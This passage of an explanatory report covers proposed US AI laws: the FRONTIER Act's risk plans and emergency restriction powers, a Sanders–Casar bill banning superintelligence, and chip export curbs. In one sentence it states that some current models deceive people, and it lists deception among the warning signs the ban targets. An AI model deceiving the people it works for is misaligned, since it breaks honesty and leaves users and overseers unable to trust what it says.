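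The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the general safety bills. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers. The bill would also let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to a court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Representative Trahan's office (2026).

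This emergency power comes close to Bengio and Hinton's proposal that governments be able to halt work on a dangerous system. But officials would have to know about the danger in time, and they, not the developer, would bear the burden of proof.

The original bill would also have barred new state rules on risk plans, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and her colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Fiefia objected to the earlier three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

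Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

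Because superintelligence is hard to define, the bill would also ban AI systems that show warning signs of it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these signs, including the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Some current models deceive people, so the bill, read strictly, might ban products already on sale. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that favours safety rules, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

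Few legislators have gone as far. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban before 2027. In a letter dated 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper asked his party's leaders to "consider banning" recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January. It adds that Amodei had just announced a halt to Anthropic's development of its most advanced models, which no law required.

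The measures closest to passing deal with chips. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence law, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bills would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said they would let officials tell which country an exported chip had gone to. MIRI's treaty would also track chips, but its purpose is to let both countries stop developing more advanced AI, whereas Congress wants to stay ahead of China.

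A general safety law will need Republican votes even in the new Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. If Trump vetoed one, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Trahan could probably get her revised bill through the House without Obernolte, but she would need Republicans like him to make it law.
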